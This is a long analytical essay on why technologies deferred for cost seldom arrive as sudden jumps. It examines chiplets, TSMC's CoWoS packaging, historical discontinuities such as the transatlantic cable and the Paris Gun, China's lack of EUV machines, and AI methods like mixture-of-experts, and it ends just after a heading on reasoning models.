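Chipmakers put off adopting chiplets mainly because transistors kept getting cheaper. *Pioneering Chiplet Technology and Design* (White, Naffziger and colleagues, 2021) recalls that for decades the number of transistors in a given area doubled every 18 to 24 months at roughly constant cost. A design that needed two dies would therefore fit on one about two years later. Chipmakers repeatedly used multi-die packages to gain a temporary lead, then dropped them. Intel put two dual-core dies in one package to sell a four-core processor in 2006, and had a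 single die with four cores by 2008. AMD did the same for servers in 2010, with two six-core dies, and Intel's single dies had overtaken it by 2014.

Signals between dies are also slower and use more energy, because they travel further through thicker wires. *MoEntwine* (2025) reports 0.1 picojoules per bit for the best links between dies on a shared silicon base, compared with 1.3 for NVLink, which connects Nvidia's separately packaged processors. At 8 terabytes a second, the first uses 6 watts and the second 83. Packages of the 1990s and 2000s had nothing as good as the shared silicon base, so splitting a chip made it slower and increased its power use.

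Packaging and the extra design work also cost money. Feng and Ma (2022) modelled these costs in *Chiplet Actuary*. On a mature 14 nm process, splitting a large chip saved up to 35% through better yield, but the package and connecting circuits accounted for more than 25% of the total cost with the cheapest kind of package and more than 50% with the most advanced. Each additional die design also needs its own masks. For a single product with 800 square millimetres of circuits at 5 nm, splitting saved money only once production reached about two million units.

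### The yield arithmetic

Splitting became worthwhile as chips grew. A simple model assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random, so the share of dies that work is

Y = exp(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. AMD's engineers compared the first EPYC, which had four dies of 213 square millimetres, with a hypothetical single die of 777 square millimetres. The four dies total 852 square millimetres, about 10% more, because each needs circuits to communicate with the others. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the arithmetic is as follows.

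| | One large die | Four small dies |
|---|---|---|
| Total area | 777 mm² | 852 mm² |
| Share of dies that work | 46% | 81% |
| Silicon used per working processor | 1,690 mm² | 1,054 mm² |

The four small dies need 62% as much silicon. AMD estimated that they cost about 59% as much, according to a 2021 company paper quoted by The Next Platform. The simple model also gives 59% at 0.11 defects per square centimetre, which suggests that AMD's estimate covers silicon and leaves out most of the packaging.

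The actual saving is smaller for two reasons. Real defects cluster, so they hit fewer large dies than the formula predicts. With the clustered formula that Feng and Ma use, and a typical clustering value of 3, the ratio is about two-thirds. Chipmakers also recover part of the loss by selling large dies with one or two faulty cores switched off.

The model also gives a break-even size. Suppose a chip of area A can be split into four dies with 10% more silicon in total, and the extra packaging costs a fraction p of what the large die costs. Splitting is cheaper when

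D × A > ln(1.1 ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ 0.725

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the break-even area is about 130 square millimetres if packaging costs nothing extra, 440 if p is 20%, and 620 if p is 30%. These areas halve on a new process with twice as many defects. So the best choice depends on the chip's size and the age of the process, and makers of the largest chips reach break-even first.

Chips were approaching these sizes in the 2010s. Chip Scale Review (2022) attributes AMD's move to chiplets to the fact that shrinks had slowed while demand for computing had not, which made dies grow at an unsustainable rate. Dies also could not grow beyond 858 square millimetres, the area a printing machine can expose at once, called a reticle. High-NA EUV machines print a smaller area, which is another reason to split chips. The switch to chiplets is another example of the buffer effect.

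### AMD's evidence and its critics

AMD's second EPYC generation, in 2019, went further. It had up to eight small processor dies, printed at 7 nm, around one larger die that handled memory and other connections. The larger die was printed on an older process because its circuits gain too little from a finer one to justify the cost. According to Tech Design Forum's *Scaling costs tip balance toward chiplets for AMD server processors*, AMD's Sam Naffziger said that a single die with 64 cores (the units that each run a program) was unachievable, and that a single 48-core die would have cost twice as much as the chiplet version. Even a 16-core chiplet processor cost only about 60% as much as a single-die version.

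Feng and Ma reproduced AMD's savings of up to 50% on the dies for this later design, but objected that AMD had left out the cost of packaging them together. In their model, packaging made up 30% of the cost of a 16-core processor, and the advantage shrank further as 7 nm yields improved. Their criticism is sound for manufacturing costs, but AMD also split the chip so that it could sell the same dies in different numbers to different customers. In Feng and Ma's own results, using one chiplet in three products cut the chip design cost of the largest by nearly three-quarters.

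AMD's saving in 2017 was equivalent to only a few years of ordinary progress. If the cost per transistor falls by 28% every two years, as in Jones's model, a cost ratio of 0.59 equals 3.2 years of progress. If packaging adds back 20% of the large die's cost, the saving equals 1.4 years. Buyers did not see a jump of even that size, because nobody had sold the 777-square-millimetre chip that AMD used for comparison.

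### Did server processors jump?

The core count of the largest server processor is the measure most likely to show a jump. The table covers x86 processors, which Intel and AMD make.

| Year | Most cores in one processor | Dies with cores |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 12 (AMD) | 2 |
| 2015 | 18 (Intel) | 1 |
| 2016 | 24 (Intel) | 1 |
| 2017 | 32 (AMD) | 4 |
| 2019 | 64 (AMD) | 8 |
| 2020 | 64 (AMD) | 8 |

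The maximum core count grew by 12% a year from 2010 to 2016. On that trend, its doubling between 2017 and 2019 is a discontinuity of 4.0 years. Measured from 2016, before AMD's first EPYC, the 64-core processor is 5.5 years ahead of the trend. But the 2010 record was set by a two-die package. The best single die that year had eight cores, and the trend from there is 20% a year, which reduces the 2019 discontinuity to 1.8 years. All of these figures are below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, although most are larger than any discontinuity EUV produced.

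Chiplets were not the only reason core counts rose, either. The 2019 processors also moved from 14 nm to 7 nm, and if one 7 nm die could hold at most about 48 cores, chiplets raised the maximum by only a third.

Price and power changed less than the core count. The next table compares the launch list prices and rated power of three processors: an Intel model that was among the best value at the top of the range in 2016, and the largest EPYC from each of two generations.

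| | Xeon E5-2699 v4 (2016) | EPYC 7601 (2017) | EPYC 7742 (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cores | 22 | 32 | 64 |
| List price | $4,115 | $4,200 | $6,950 |
| Rated power | 145 W | 180 W | 225 W |
| Cores per $1,000 | 5.3 | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| Cores per 100 W | 15 | 18 | 28 |

Between 2017 and 2019 the number of cores doubled, but cores per dollar rose by only 21% and cores per watt by 60%. Each core also became roughly 15% faster at the same clock speed, so performance per dollar rose by about 40%. Performance per dollar would have had to triple to be ten years ahead of a trend of even 10% a year. The core count rose more because a package with more dies contains more silicon, which the customer must pay for and power.

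The largest increase in cores per dollar, 42%, came in 2017, probably as much because of competition as because of chiplets. AMD had almost no server business left and priced its processors to win customers, while Intel charged about $10,000 for its 28-core model. In early 2020 Intel began selling a very similar 28-core processor for two-processor servers at $3,950. The lower price gave Intel's customers a large gain that the company had been withholding, but at 7.1 cores per $1,000 they still got slightly fewer than AMD had offered since 2017.

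Energy efficiency rose more smoothly, and AMD drove the increase from about 2018, according to *16 Years of SPEC Power* (Tröpgen, Schöne and colleagues, 2024). The paper analyzed 676 results from a standard test of how much work a server does per watt. AMD processors produced 98 of the 100 most efficient results. In one pair of similar servers from 2023, the AMD machine was 2.09 times as efficient as the Intel one. Splitting the processor into several dies cannot by itself explain that gap, because the Intel processor also had four dies and AMD's was made with a more advanced process. The test also favors simple integer work. On a separate test of raw speed in scientific calculations, the AMD machine was 1.53 times as fast.

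### CoWoS: too expensive at seven cents

AMD's first server packages joined dies through an ordinary circuit board inside the package. TSMC had developed a better method several years earlier but could hardly sell it. Shang-Yi Chiang, who led TSMC's research, describes this in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022).

When Chiang returned to TSMC in 2009, circuit-board wiring had barely improved in 20 years. The distance between wires had shrunk from perhaps 150 micrometres to 110, while TSMC could easily print wires on silicon a thousand times closer together. Graphics processors had to sit far from their memory chips because the connecting wires were so wide. His team estimated by simulation that this distance wasted about 30% of the speed and 60% of the power. Putting the processor and its memory side by side on a slice of silicon, called an interposer, would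 bring almost as much benefit as two generations of chip technology. TSMC's chief executive, Morris Chang, immediately approved 400 engineers and $100 million of equipment.

The result, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), worked, and it needed no new printing machines because it used wiring technology three generations old. But Nvidia, whose graphics processors had inspired the project, praised it but did not buy it. An Nvidia manager told Chiang that TSMC wanted a 30% margin while packaging firms accepted 5%, and that TSMC was less flexible about inventory. Chiang later realized that customers were also afraid to base a product on an untried method. He says he "became a joke in the company". The only buyer was Xilinx, a maker of reprogrammable chips, which ordered 50 wafers a month to join four dies into one large product.

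Chiang learned the reason over dinner with a vice president of Qualcomm, then TSMC's biggest customer, who said he would pay one cent per square millimetre. Chiang's team calculated that CoWoS cost seven cents. TSMC then designed a cheaper package, InFO, which gave up some performance to meet the one-cent target. It sold very well and helped TSMC win Apple's business.

Seven cents per square millimetre is a much larger share of the price of a phone processor than of an AI accelerator (a processor specialized for AI calculations). CoWoS would have cost $7 instead of $1 for a phone processor of 100 square millimetres, which sells for tens of dollars. The largest packages TSMC now makes have an interposer of 5.5 reticles, or about 4,700 square millimetres, which would cost $330 at the same rate. That is about 1% of the price of a $30,000 accelerator. Nvidia adopted CoWoS for a data-centre processor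 in 2016, and demand rose much further once companies began training and running large AI models. Chiang says he had not foreseen AI when he proposed the technology.

CoWoS is therefore a clear example of a technology deferred because of its cost. Its break-even point moved because buyers became willing to pay more, which is one of the few conditions under which the break-even argument allows a sudden jump.

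### Accelerators and packages in 2026

AI accelerators did gain from the new packages, though less abruptly than the history might suggest. Nvidia's largest data-centre processors had 21 billion transistors in 2017 and 80 billion in 2022, on a single processor die each time, which is growth of 31% a year. Blackwell, its 2024 design, joined two dies that were each close to the reticle limit and had 208 billion. The discontinuity is

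ln(208 ÷ 80) ÷ ln(1.305) − 2 ≈ 1.6 years

Its successor, Rubin, reached 336 billion transistors in 2026. That is growth of 27% a year, close to the old rate, so the two-die package raised the trend a little without making it steeper. Customers also pay for two large dies instead of one, so transistors per dollar rose by much less than transistors per package.

Christophe Fouquet of ASML said in June that AI chips no longer scale through better single dies alone (Vels, 2026, *ASML sees AI influencing every stage*). Chiplets still cost more to package, but this matters less for accelerators than for cheap chips. *Chiplet-Gym* (2024) estimated that packaging an accelerator made of chiplets costs 1.3 to 2.5 times as much as packaging a single die, and that the savings on silicon outweigh the extra packaging cost.

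TSMC (2026) plans to increase its package size from 5.5 reticles today to 14 in 2028, enough for about ten large processor dies and 20 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that accelerators use. In 2029 it plans to release larger versions and a separate 40-reticle product that fills most of a wafer. Package size has grown by 29% a year since 2024, when it was 3.3 reticles. The 14-reticle package would arrive 1.7 years ahead of that trend, and the 40-reticle product 4.8 years ahead. Both are still plans, and the comparison is of size, a product feature of the kind that jumps more often than value for money.

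Bigger packages bring back the yield problem in another form. TrendForce (2026) reports that 98% to 99% of TSMC's 5.5-reticle packages work. If these packages hold about a dozen parts and each part is equally likely to fail, the 98% figure implies that about 95% of 30-part packages would work. Each failed package would waste up to ten good processor dies and 20 stacks of memory.

### Capacity as a brake

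When AI companies became willing to pay for CoWoS, TSMC could not supply it immediately. CoWoS output had started at 50 wafers a month in the early 2010s. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), citing the Taiwanese outlet TechNews, estimates that it will reach 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. That is a 2,600-fold increase, but over about 14 years it averages about 75% a year.

Packaging capacity has recently grown faster. TSMC's head of packaging said in August that it had doubled three years in a row and that the gap between supply and demand was narrowing, according to Wallstreetcn's *TSMC's "Mr. CoWoS"* (2026). Yet in July TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, had told analysts that packaging capacity was so tight that it "limits my customers' growth" (TSMC, 2026). He welcomed competition from Intel's rival package because more packaging elsewhere would let TSMC sell more wafers.

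Limited capacity can spread the gains from an advance over several years. Suppose the new package doubles the performance of an accelerator, and there is enough capacity to use it for 10% of accelerators in the first year, 20% in the second, 40% in the third, 80% in the fourth and all of them in the fifth. The average accelerator then improves by 10%, 9%, 17%, 29% and 11% in successive years, on top of other progress. The performance of the best accelerator on sale still doubles in the first year. Limited capacity matters most for the world's total computing power, which depends on how many accelerators factories can make.

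Scarcity also raises prices, which shifts part of the gain from buyers to the supplier. TSMC is reportedly considering a 20% price increase for CoWoS, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Limited supply also determines which buyers benefit first. Nvidia and Apple still take most of TSMC's advanced production and packaging, according to supply-chain sources cited in Chen (2026), *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*.

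More money can speed up the expansion only to a limited degree, because equipment for new packaging lines takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. The article also cites market rumours that output will reach 200,000 wafers a month or more in 2027. AsiaAI.FYI gives a target of 260,000 by 2028, or 41% growth a year from the end of 2026, which is slower than the recent doublings.

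A larger jump would have required spare packaging lines when demand surged, and TSMC had no reason to build them while its only customer wanted 50 wafers a month. A technology deferred for cost usually lacks factories as well as buyers, and the factories take years to build after the buyers appear. The shortage can also move elsewhere in the supply chain. TSMC's packaging head expects the next shortage after memory to be in substrates, the boards that hold the finished interposers.

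## Cases in which long-delayed technology arrived suddenly

Chipmaking has so far produced no jump of ten years or more, but it is a single industry in which a few rich companies constantly compare the same machines. Other technologies have jumped much further. The largest collection of such cases is in the study for which AI Impacts devised its formula.

### Ten jumps of more than a century

AI Impacts examined 38 trends, ranging from the height of buildings to the price of books. It found that 63 events had produced 88 discontinuities, or jumps at least ten years ahead of the previous trend. Most departed from trends so short or noisy that the researchers gave the jumps little weight. Ten events put some measure more than 100 years ahead of a clear trend.

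| Event | Measure that jumped | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second working cable, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
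| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

On average, 14% of the progress in a trend came from jumps of this kind. In the 12 trends that had at least one, the share was 38%.

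Discontinuities were much more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Six of those 22 measured a product's overall performance, and they had only two discontinuities between them, both of less than a century's progress. This is what the break-even argument predicts. The study has few measures of value for money, though. AI Impacts found no clear jump in the price of books or the cost-effectiveness of explosives, but the data were poor.

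### How common jumps are

These figures overstate how often technologies jump. AI Impacts studied cases that people had suggested as likely discontinuities, and paid a bounty for good suggestions, so it describes its rates as a loose upper bound. Nearly a third of its trends had a robust jump of over a century of progress, but the share would be lower among trends picked at random.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the bias by choosing the technologies before asking whether they had jumped. He took 50 from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, read about each, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of them big. He guessed that about a third of the 12 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which gives 4 in 50, or roughly 10%.

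The guess of a third has some support. AI Impacts had also studied seven of the technologies he considered plausible cases of a big jump, and had confirmed a large, robust jump in three of them.

Sempere also estimated that jumps took an average of 88 years to arrive in the 11 big cases after 1750, counting from the start of the technology or from 1750 if it was older. That implies a yearly chance of about 1% for a technology that will jump at some point, and 0.1% for one that may never jump. For AI, he raised the 10% chance of ever jumping to about 30%, using his judgement rather than a calculation.

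Sempere relied on a quick reading of encyclopedia entries, and he suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. His list also mixes broad fields such as robotics with narrow products such as condoms. A broad field contains many trends, any one of which may jump, but Sempere found big jumps in 24% of both the broad and the narrow entries. The 10% figure is the chance for a whole technology over its whole history, so the chance for one particular advance is much lower. In AI Impacts' data, even with its bias towards jumps, only 1.4% of new data points were robust jumps of over a century.

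### Feasible before anyone built it

Most of the ten events are weak evidence about deferral for cost. Nuclear weapons and the ceramic superconductor followed discoveries in physics, so there was no earlier working version that cost had kept out of use. The Paris Gun, the Great Eastern and the transatlantic cable are more relevant.

The Paris Gun bombarded Paris from about 120 kilometres away in 1918. Its shells climbed to 42.3 kilometres, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020). Grace suggests only that such a gun may have been feasible for some time, and the history of its development partly supports this. According to Porter's *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), a manager at the arms maker Krupp proposed the gun in late 1916, and the army approved it on condition that it was ready within 14 months. Krupp started from surplus naval guns to save time, but it still had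 engineering problems to solve because the shells had to leave the barrel at 1,500 metres a second, faster than any before them.

The Paris Gun's range jumped past that of earlier artillery because a government at war was suddenly willing to pay a very high price to frighten a city. A measure of value for money would have fallen, because each 106-kilogram shell carried only 7 kilograms of explosive and the barrel needed reboring after 65 shots.

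The Great Eastern was about six times larger by volume than any other ship when it was launched. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* puts it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend through the largest warships of the Royal Navy. The warships' growth also fits a hyperbola, which puts the Great Eastern only 11 to 13 years ahead. However, the hyperbola implied ships of unlimited size by about 1869, so it was no better as a forecast.

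Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the Great Eastern for a route to the Far East that never had enough passengers. Its first American voyage earned $120,000, when the company had expected $700,000. After overheads of $72,000, what was left covered less than ten days of the company's interest payments. One ambitious designer with trusting investors was enough to break the record for length, but value for money did not jump, and no one built a longer ship for 41 years.

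The transatlantic cable is the most serious counterexample, because its value seems to have jumped as well. Before 1858, the fastest ships took over a week to carry a message between New York and London. The first cable was barely usable. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018) reports that a 98-word message from Queen Victoria took 16 hours to send, and that an engineer then destroyed the cable's insulation by raising the voltage to strengthen the signal. Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

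The 1866 cable worked and, according to The Durango Herald, was profitable right away. Pingdom reports that prices were so high at first that the customers were mainly governments and large companies. Some customers paid heavily for speed. In 1870 an editor at the New York Tribune spent $5,000 to transmit one report on the Franco-Prussian War.

The cable's immediate profits suggest that investors had waited past the break-even point. Because ships were improving slowly, even a short delay made the eventual jump equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. But only part of the eight-year delay was due to excessive caution. The 1858 cable had shown that the technology was unreliable, and the successful cable was about twice as heavy. An attempt the year before the successful one had ended when the cable snapped after more than a thousand miles.

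The size of the jump also depends partly on the choice of measure. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* notes that a measure confined to the Atlantic excludes the telegraphs already working on land, which makes a jump more likely. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) used a broader measure, the amount of information a link can carry multiplied by the distance it covers, and found no discontinuity of ten years or more between 1840 and 2015. The page warns of uncorrected errors, which its researchers think are unlikely to change this conclusion.

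### Steady progress behind a threshold

Transatlantic flight and the intercontinental missile arrived suddenly for a reason unrelated to price. Both technologies had been improving steadily, but neither counted toward the record for crossing the ocean until it had enough range to get across.

The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Aircraft speed then improved much faster than ship speed for 16 years, but this did not affect the transatlantic speed record because no aircraft could fly the roughly 1,600 miles. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop crossing in 1919, in a modified bomber, the record reflected all 16 years of progress at once.

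For a missile, the jump followed from the laws of motion. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so its range fixes its speed. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees, the angle that needs the least speed, moves horizontally at

horizontal speed = √(g × range ÷ 2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For a crossing of 2,600 kilometres this gives about 3,600 metres a second, or 7,000 knots. The previous record, which a Lockheed Constellation set in 1945, was 288 knots. A missile slow enough to avoid a jump of a century would have flown less than 300 kilometres, as AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* shows.

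In both cases, practical value improved later than speed. Alcock and Brown proved that a plane could cross the Atlantic nonstop, but liners went on carrying the passengers for many years. The first intercontinental missile, the Soviet R-7, cut the flight time from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. But its launch sites were too large to hide from spy planes, and it took up to 20 hours to prepare for launch, according to New Space Economy. With that preparation included, the missile could have arrived later than a bomber that was ready to take off.

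Grace points out that an observer could have predicted the missile jump by tracking rockets separately from aircraft. A forecaster who tracked only the record would have had no warning. When a jump comes from a technology crossing a threshold rather than from a discovery, forecasters can measure the technology's speed and range for years before it enters the main record, and can estimate when it will cross the threshold.

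### Delays imposed from outside

A ban or a war can hold a technology back well past its break-even point while the things it depends on keep improving. If the obstacle then disappears, progress might jump back to the old trend. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for examples in several hundred graphs, taken from the discontinuity study and a database of technology costs. His criteria were a clear trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back to the old line. He found no graph that fully matched.

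Land speed records came closest to a sudden jump after a long delay. The record stalled in 1939, when industry turned to the war, and rose little until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car first set the record in 1963, and the record then rose extremely fast for two years. It did not quite return to the trend of the 1920s and 1930s, and then it stalled again. Few people spent much money on these cars, so the long delay probably reflects a lack of interest as well as the war.

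Optical fibre and particle accelerators both caught up after a pause, but the causes were technical. Each generation of optical fibre replaced the last after one major change, except the fourth, which needed three at once. It therefore arrived late and brought a larger improvement, which returned fibre to its trend. Particle accelerators alternated between slow periods, as one design reached its limits, and fast periods after engineers found a new one. These cases resemble chipmaking's late move to EUV more than the end of a ban.

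American Prohibition, which lasted from 1920 to 1933, is one of the few bans that a government completely reversed. Heninger could not find comparable costs for alcohol before and after the ban. Consumption was lower after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost.

Few people expect nuclear power to catch up with its old cost trend. American reactors became cheaper in the 1960s, before stricter regulation drove their costs up. Advocates of looser rules hope for a tenfold fall, back to the costs of the 1960s. Reactors would have to become about a million times cheaper to return fully to the old trend.

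Heninger suggests that catch-up is rare because governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and skilled people leave a banned field, and suppliers slow down when they lose a large customer. Race-car builders bought so few engines that losing their business did not slow jet development, whereas AI companies buy a large share of the world's advanced processors. A pause in AI would therefore slow the development of the hardware that was supposed to accumulate during it.

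His search is better evidence that complete reversals are rare than that they have no effect, because almost no technology in his data went through a long ban that ended cleanly. A discussion of the study, *are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, considers the US Navy between the world wars as a partial match. But naval tonnage depends mostly on how much a country spends on its fleet, so it is weak evidence about technology.

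A ban can also redirect effort. The Treaty of Versailles prohibited Germany from keeping the Paris Gun, and in the 1930s the German army turned to rockets as a replacement. In 1942 one of them, the V-2, broke the gun's altitude record at a height 120 years ahead of the trend.

### China without EUV

China's chipmakers now face such a delay. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has not let ASML sell them EUV machines. China's largest contract manufacturer, SMIC, has instead pushed immersion machines and multipatterning further than its foreign rivals did. By 2022 it was making 7 nm-class chips, about four years after TSMC, and in 2023 Huawei sold a phone that used one. In late 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights examined a processor made with a newer SMIC process and found that process denser than its predecessor, but still clearly less dense than the 5 nm processes that TSMC and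 Samsung introduced in 2020.

Evidence on cost and yield is weaker, because SMIC publishes neither. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in February 2024 that SMIC charged 40% to 50% more than TSMC for comparable chips and that its yield was less than a third of TSMC's. The lack of EUV can probably explain only part of the yield gap. Jones estimates that a 5 nm process without EUV needs 41 more masks than one with it. For those masks to cut the yield to a third, each would have to spoil about 2.6% of the chips, a very high rate.

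These figures allow a rough estimate of the jump EUV would bring if governments lifted the controls. If the machines removed SMIC's entire price premium at once, customers would gain two to two and a half years of progress at Jones's rate of a 28% fall in cost per transistor every two years. A threefold fall in cost, enough to close the whole yield gap, would equal less than seven years. Both jumps are below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, even when measured against China's own trend.

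China is also trying to build the machines itself. Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed the effort in October 2026, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). That month a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt prototype light source that it says is 90% Chinese in origin. In *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, Li (2026) estimates that the light source is three to five years from mass production, with power and long-term stability the main obstacles.

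The Chinese prototype is roughly where ASML was in 2010, seven years before ASML's light source was strong enough for mass production, although engineers who know that a design works can usually move faster than those who had to prove it. Jo (2026) is similarly cautious in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. James (2026) reports in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that a separate Chinese EUV prototype had not produced any chips by August.

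The older machines are closer to use. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China began producing its own immersion machines in 2026 for limited commercial use. But James gives a target of five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. Chinese suppliers are much stronger in etching and deposition equipment, which self-aligned multipatterning uses heavily, so China is relatively well placed to use the method that the controls force on it.

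A Chinese EUV machine will probably enter factories gradually. It will compete with a process that uses six to eight immersion exposures per layer, whereas EUV at TSMC had to replace only three. A machine too slow and unreliable to break even in Taiwan could therefore do so in China. A government that wants independence from foreign suppliers may accept one even earlier, at a loss. Both pressures favour early adoption with small initial gains over a sudden leap in value.

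### Technologies that nobody came back to

Some deferred technologies never arrive at all. Around 2000, chipmakers expected to follow 193 nm light with light of 157 nm, and equipment companies spent several years developing the machines. Air absorbs 157 nm light, and the lenses had to be made from calcium fluoride crystals, which were expensive and distorted the image. Engineers then found that a film of water under an ordinary 193 nm lens had a similar effect. Water shortens the wavelength by its refractive index, 1.44, which gives

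193 ÷ 1.44 = 134 nm

Immersion lithography gave 193 nm light an effective wavelength shorter than 157 nm, and chipmakers could keep most of their existing equipment. Intel dropped 157 nm lithography from its plans in 2003, and the rest of the industry soon followed.

Chipmakers also abandoned a move to larger wafers. Intel, Samsung and TSMC announced in 2008 that they would work towards replacing 300-millimetre wafers with 450-millimetre ones, which would each have held 2.25 times as many chips. But exposure time depends on the area a machine prints, so larger wafers would have done little to make lithography cheaper, and equipment makers would have had to spend huge sums redesigning every tool for a handful of customers. ASML suspended its work in 2013, and the joint programme ended a few years later. TSMC's Shang-Yi Chiang recalled in his oral history that he had also opposed the change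 for competitive reasons, because it would have pitted TSMC against two much larger companies.

In both cases the old method kept improving until the new one could no longer break even with it. The X-ray, electron and ion methods that once ranked above EUV never reached mass production either.

Studies that start from famous technologies miss such failures. An encyclopedia's history of technology mostly covers things that people adopted, and AI Impacts' trends follow records that somebody set. A technology that engineers demonstrated and then dropped is unlikely to appear in either. Sempere's 10% is therefore closer to the chance that a successful technology produces a jump than to the chance that one still in the laboratory will.

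## AI methods that were known but too expensive to use

AI researchers have also left working methods unused for years. The first three methods in the table are now standard, so forecasters can look for a jump when each was adopted, as they can with EUV. The fourth is not yet standard.

| Method | Worked by | In leading systems from | What filled the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks for images | 1989 | 2012 | Image features designed by hand |
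| Mixture-of-experts | 1991 | about 2023 | Larger models without experts |
| Long reasoning, trained on checkable problems | 2016, in games | September 2024 | Larger training runs on text |
| Alternatives to attention | 2021 | Partial use in some open models | Faster ways of computing attention |

### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors to every part of an image, so it has far fewer adjustable numbers (parameters) than a network that learns each position separately. Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained one to read handwritten postcodes in 1989. Recognising everyday objects in photographs required much larger networks, and researchers lacked the labelled images and computing power to train them. Most instead designed image features by hand and fed them to simpler statistical programs.

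Both obstacles shrank around 2010. The ImageNet competition supplied 1.2 million labelled photographs, and researchers had learned to train networks on graphics processors made for video games. In 2012 a convolutional network called AlexNet won the competition after five to six days of training on two such processors. The winners' error rate, the share of images for which the right label was missing from a program's five best guesses, had been 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet's was 16.4% without extra training images. The logarithmic form of AI Impacts' formula gives

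ln(25.8 ÷ 16.4) ÷ ln(28.2 ÷ 25.8) − 1 ≈ 4.1 years

AI Impacts likewise found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, whether it used the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse. This estimate is weak because the earlier trend rests on only two competitions. The later trend is clearer. The winning error rate fell by about 40% a year after AlexNet, reaching 3.6% in 2015, compared with a 9% fall the year before AlexNet. At the later pace, AlexNet's whole improvement equaled less than a year of progress. A forecaster in 2011 would have missed a small jump and a much larger change in the rate of improvement.

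### Mixture-of-experts

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small gate that picks a few of them for each piece of input. The model can therefore have many parameters but use only a small share of them in each calculation. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton described the idea in 1991. In 2017 a Google team led by Noam Shazeer used it in language models with up to 137 billion parameters.

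Most developers nevertheless kept building dense models, which use every parameter for every word. Experts take up memory even when idle, the chips that hold them must exchange data constantly, and the gate tends to send too much of the work to a few experts. Meanwhile, dense models kept improving as developers spent more on training them.

Open models began to switch in late 2023. The names of some now give both the total number of parameters and the smaller number used at a time. The research group Epoch AI lists one version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, released in February 2026, as "397B-A17B", which means it has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion, about 4%, at a time.

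The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much mixture-of-experts could contribute. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of processor time to train. Meta's dense Llama 3.1, released five months earlier, took 30.84 million hours on more powerful processors for its final training run, according to Epoch AI. V3 also scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, with 133 points against Llama's 129. Mixture-of-experts explains only part of the elevenfold difference in training time, since DeepSeek also used a more compact form of attention (the operation that relates each word to the others) and calculated with fewer digits where it could.

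Estimates of how much training computing power mixture-of-experts alone saves vary widely. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a factor of two from the literature. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies, one with a sevenfold saving at 10²² training operations and one with a twentyfold saving at 10²⁰. The computing power used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the three estimates equal 0.5, 1.4 and 2.1 years of growth.

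Even the largest gain is far below a ten-year discontinuity, and developers spread it over several years by switching at different times. DeepSeek-V3 was slightly below the trend line for the best models of its kind. Epoch's trend starts with OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, so the index doesn't show what happened earlier. Press reports described GPT-4 as a mixture-of-experts model, but OpenAI did not publish its design.

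### Reasoning and reinforcement learning before o1

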